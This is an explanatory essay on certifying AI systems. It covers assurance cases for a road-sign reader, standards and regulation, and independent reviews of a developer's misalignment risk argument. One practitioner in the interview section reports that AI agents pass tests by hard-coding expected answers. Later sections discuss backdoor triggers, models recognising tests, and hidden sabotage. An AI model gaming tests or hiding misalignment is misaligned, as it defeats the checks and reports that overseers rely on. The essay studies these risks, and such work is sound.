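In 2023 Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter, who had all worked on the white paper, reduced the approach to three elements: a precise definition of where the system will be used, a minimum performance based on the risk, and a test on independent random samples from that domain. The definition is the hardest part for a system that reads road signs, because someone has to decide how often snow, dirt and roadworks should appear in the sample. The sample also can't include changes to the roads that happen after it is collected.

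This is a good answer to the claim that certification is impossible, but it accepts that the result will be an estimate. It works well when occasional errors are tolerable and much less well for the most demanding targets. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed an architect of driver-assistance software whose target is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). At the target rate, this chance falls to 5% when T = ln(20)/λ, about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years of driving without a failure. If the builders changed the model, the test would have to start again. Testing can therefore provide only part of the evidence for such a target, and the rest has to come from the design of the car.

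### An assurance case for the sign reader

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building assurance cases for machine learning in 2021. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and it has six stages. Each stage produces evidence and an argument about what the evidence supports. For the sign reader, they might go as follows:

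1. Scope. The engineers describe the car and what could go wrong. The car sets its speed from the signs, so the main hazard is reading a limit as higher than it is. Suppose they can tolerate one uncorrected overstatement per 100,000 signs, and that a check against a map corrects 99 out of 100. The sign reader may then overstate one limit in 1,000.
2. Requirements. They turn this into a precise requirement for the model, which includes the weather, the lighting and the distance at which it must read the sign.
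3. Data. They show that the photographs are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for these conditions, and they keep one set away from the developers.
4. Training. They justify the architecture and the training method, and test the model internally.
5. Verification. An independent team tests the model on the hidden set and may add formal proofs. If it overstates none of 3,000 independent signs, the true rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%.
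6. Deployment. They show that the model still meets the requirement with the car's camera and chip, and that the car can cope with its errors.

The sign reader from the earlier example, which misclassified 2% of its test pictures, would have trouble at the fifth stage, because it could meet the requirement only if at most one in 20 of its mistakes overstated a limit.

The four trust factors provide evidence for only some of the claims in this argument.

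| Claim | Evidence from the trust factors | What else the builders need |
|---|---|---|
| One overstatement per 1,000 signs is acceptable | None | An analysis of braking, traffic and likely injuries |
| The listed conditions match the roads | None | A survey of roads and weather |
| The photographs represent those conditions | Verified dataset | A comparison with the survey |
| The model meets the requirement | Theoretical justification, and a little from optimisation guarantees | Tests on the hidden pictures |
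| The car runs the model that the team tested | Trusted hardware | A comparison of the compiled program with the original |
| The map corrects 99 errors out of 100 | None | Tests of the map and sign reader together |
| All of this stays true after release | None | Monitoring, and someone with the authority to withdraw the model |

The first row is easy to get wrong because the requirement above counts limits that the model overstates, but not signs that it misses. If the car is driving at 80 and the model misses a "50" sign, the car keeps going at 80. The model could miss signs constantly and still meet the requirement.

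The map claim depends on whether the two systems fail together. At roadworks, a temporary sign may show 50 while the map still has 80. If a tenth of the overstatements happen at such places, and the map is wrong in all of them, the map misses at least 10% of the errors instead of 1%. The car would then follow an overstated limit about once per 10,000 signs, ten times as often as the engineers allowed.

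Monitoring after release is difficult because the car has no correct answer to check its reading against. The carmaker could compare reports from different cars that pass the same sign. If 49 cars read "50" and one reads "80", the "80" is probably wrong. This works for random errors, such as those from glare, but a sticker that triggers a backdoor would make every car running the same model misread the sign.

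### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the builders have one claim for each of the four trust factors and hold each with 95% confidence. Each claim then has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, the sum of these chances, so the builders can guarantee only 80% confidence that all four are true.

The exact figure depends on how the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. If the claims always fail together, it is 95%. It is lowest, at 80%, when no two claims ever fail together. To guarantee 95% overall without knowing how the failures are related, the builders would need 98.75% confidence in each claim.

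The four claims don't cover every failure. If there is a 10% chance that the requirement or the conditions are wrong, or that something changes after release, the guarantee falls to 70%. With 95% confidence in each of the seven claims in the table, the guarantee would be 65%.

These figures are rough, partly because "95% confidence" means different things in different rows. For a test on hidden pictures, it means that the procedure gives a misleading bound at most 5% of the time, while for the claim that the requirement is right, it is somebody's judgement. The calculation treats both as degrees of belief. It still helps show where more evidence would be useful, since raising confidence in one claim from 99% to 99.9% achieves little while another is at 80%.

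Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can increase confidence in it. Suppose three checks each miss a bad model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that a single cause makes all three fail, they all miss it at least 10% of the time. A backdoor is one such cause, because ordinary tests, robustness checks and road trials are all likely to lack the trigger.

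People who write an assurance case may want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. An independent reviewer should therefore look for ways each claim could be false, as well as checking that each one has a document attached.

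### What the rules require

Aviation regulators are introducing AI gradually, according to how much authority it has. EASA divides applications into those that assist people, those that work with people as a team, and advanced automation. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe report that in its 2023 roadmap, EASA expected to certify the first kind from 2025 and, between 2035 and 2050, systems whose actions no human can override. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which cover the first two kinds.

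Industry standards have also been slow to arrive. In 2021 SAE, which writes engineering standards for cars and aircraft, published a document on AI in aviation subtitled "Statement of Concerns". Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe remark that the subtitle accurately described the state of certification. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, then began work on a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning.

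For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, such as when a working sign reader can't read signs covered in snow. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI, including how to manage data throughout a system's life. The driver-assistance architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed is helping to develop this standard, and is not very optimistic. He said the industry lacks the tools and methods to build assurance cases for such systems, and assurance is two to four steps behind what companies are already putting on the road.

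The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI that extend well beyond the four trust factors. Providers must manage risks, use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after they sell it. They must also take suitable measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. Most of these requirements were originally set to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

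The Act doesn't set the percentage of signs, loans or job applications that a system has to get right. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe complained in 2023 that AI laws in general describe the finished product without specifying how to achieve or measure the required performance. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details.

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers don't need an independent certifier either. They can assess their own systems and declare that they conform. The Act leaves AI components in cars and aircraft to existing vehicle and aviation law, and requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. A carmaker therefore can't determine from the AI Act alone whether the sign reader is acceptable.

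### Signatures and lists of components

Other schemes only identify exactly what a user has received. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a system for signing models. Like the signed manifests for datasets, it would reveal if someone had swapped a file on a download site. It wouldn't have stopped the malicious models on Hugging Face, because the attackers uploaded those themselves and could have signed them too.

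A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. Like attestations, these lists could help people find every model that used a poisoned dataset, but only if developers publish them and leave nothing out.

Signatures and component lists are perhaps most useful for deciding when old evidence no longer applies. If the builders test the sign reader with one compiler and ship it with another, the component lists for the tested and shipped versions will differ. The carmaker can then ask the builders to repeat the tests that depended on the compiler.

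### What practitioners say they rely on

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, aviation and banking. They asked about generative AI, both as a tool for writing software and as a part of finished systems. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does it consistently, and does nothing else.

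They differed on how to establish this. Some measure how well the system's output works in practice, while others rely on staged tests and quality gates, which are checks that work must pass before it moves on. Some accept a range of errors and watch for drift. Others treat the model as untrustworthy and limit the data it receives or the actions it can take, for instance by withholding personal data. None of these approaches depends on a proof about the model or its training. Data was the trust factor that came up most clearly, with concerns about its ownership, quality or protection in 12 of the 18 interviews.

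One practitioner, who works on modernising company software, said he didn't trust AI at all and relies instead on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates. These checks are separate from the model, but the company usually runs them itself, so they aren't independent audits. A telecoms architect argued that if one AI system writes the code, a separate one should produce the safeguards, since otherwise the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

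Several practitioners said that AI produces work faster than people can review it. One who develops crew-planning software for airlines described output that is right eight times out of ten, with no reliable way to tell which two are wrong, so someone has to check all ten. Automatic tests can help, but another practitioner warned that AI agents sometimes pass them by hard-coding the expected answers.

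Test evidence can stop applying when a system changes. A consultant on underwater vehicles described engineers who extended a $5 million vehicle's autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The driver-assistance architect tries to avoid this problem by planning what evidence to collect over the next four or five software releases, rather than treating each release as a separate case.

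The interviews are good evidence of the variety of methods in use, but not of how common each one is, because Bosch and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and didn't aim for a representative sample.

### Reviewing a developer's own argument

Nobody has a full specification of what a general-purpose language model should do, so TÜV Austria's approach doesn't apply to the largest models. Their developers sometimes publish an argument about risk instead, which outsiders can review. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, looks very much like an assurance case and has eight main claims:

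1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
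6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the unnoticed kind that appears everywhere.
7. The list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The calculation for four claims doesn't apply directly here, because some of these claims are backups for others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the third claim is false, and a 40% chance that safeguards would then fail. The risk from this route is 5% × 40%, or 2%. The seventh claim is useful because it makes the possibility of a missing threat explicit.

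Anthropic supports the third claim with four others, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models' behaviour. It says that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely", two make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". The combined rating is reasonable if the four claims are fairly independent. But the list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could undermine several of the claims at once.

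The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

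This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. Limited ability isn't one of the four trust factors, and it becomes a worse reason as models become more capable. A reviewer who accepts a conclusion for this reason hasn't confirmed that the developer's argument works.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's own later tests persuaded it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. In an earlier review of the same model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) also gave some weight to weeks of public use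 without a major incident. As with backdoors, a lack of reports is much weaker evidence about sabotage, which a model would presumably try to hide, than about something as visible as automating a whole field.

Reviewers' access also matters. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

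The first results from deeper access came in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.
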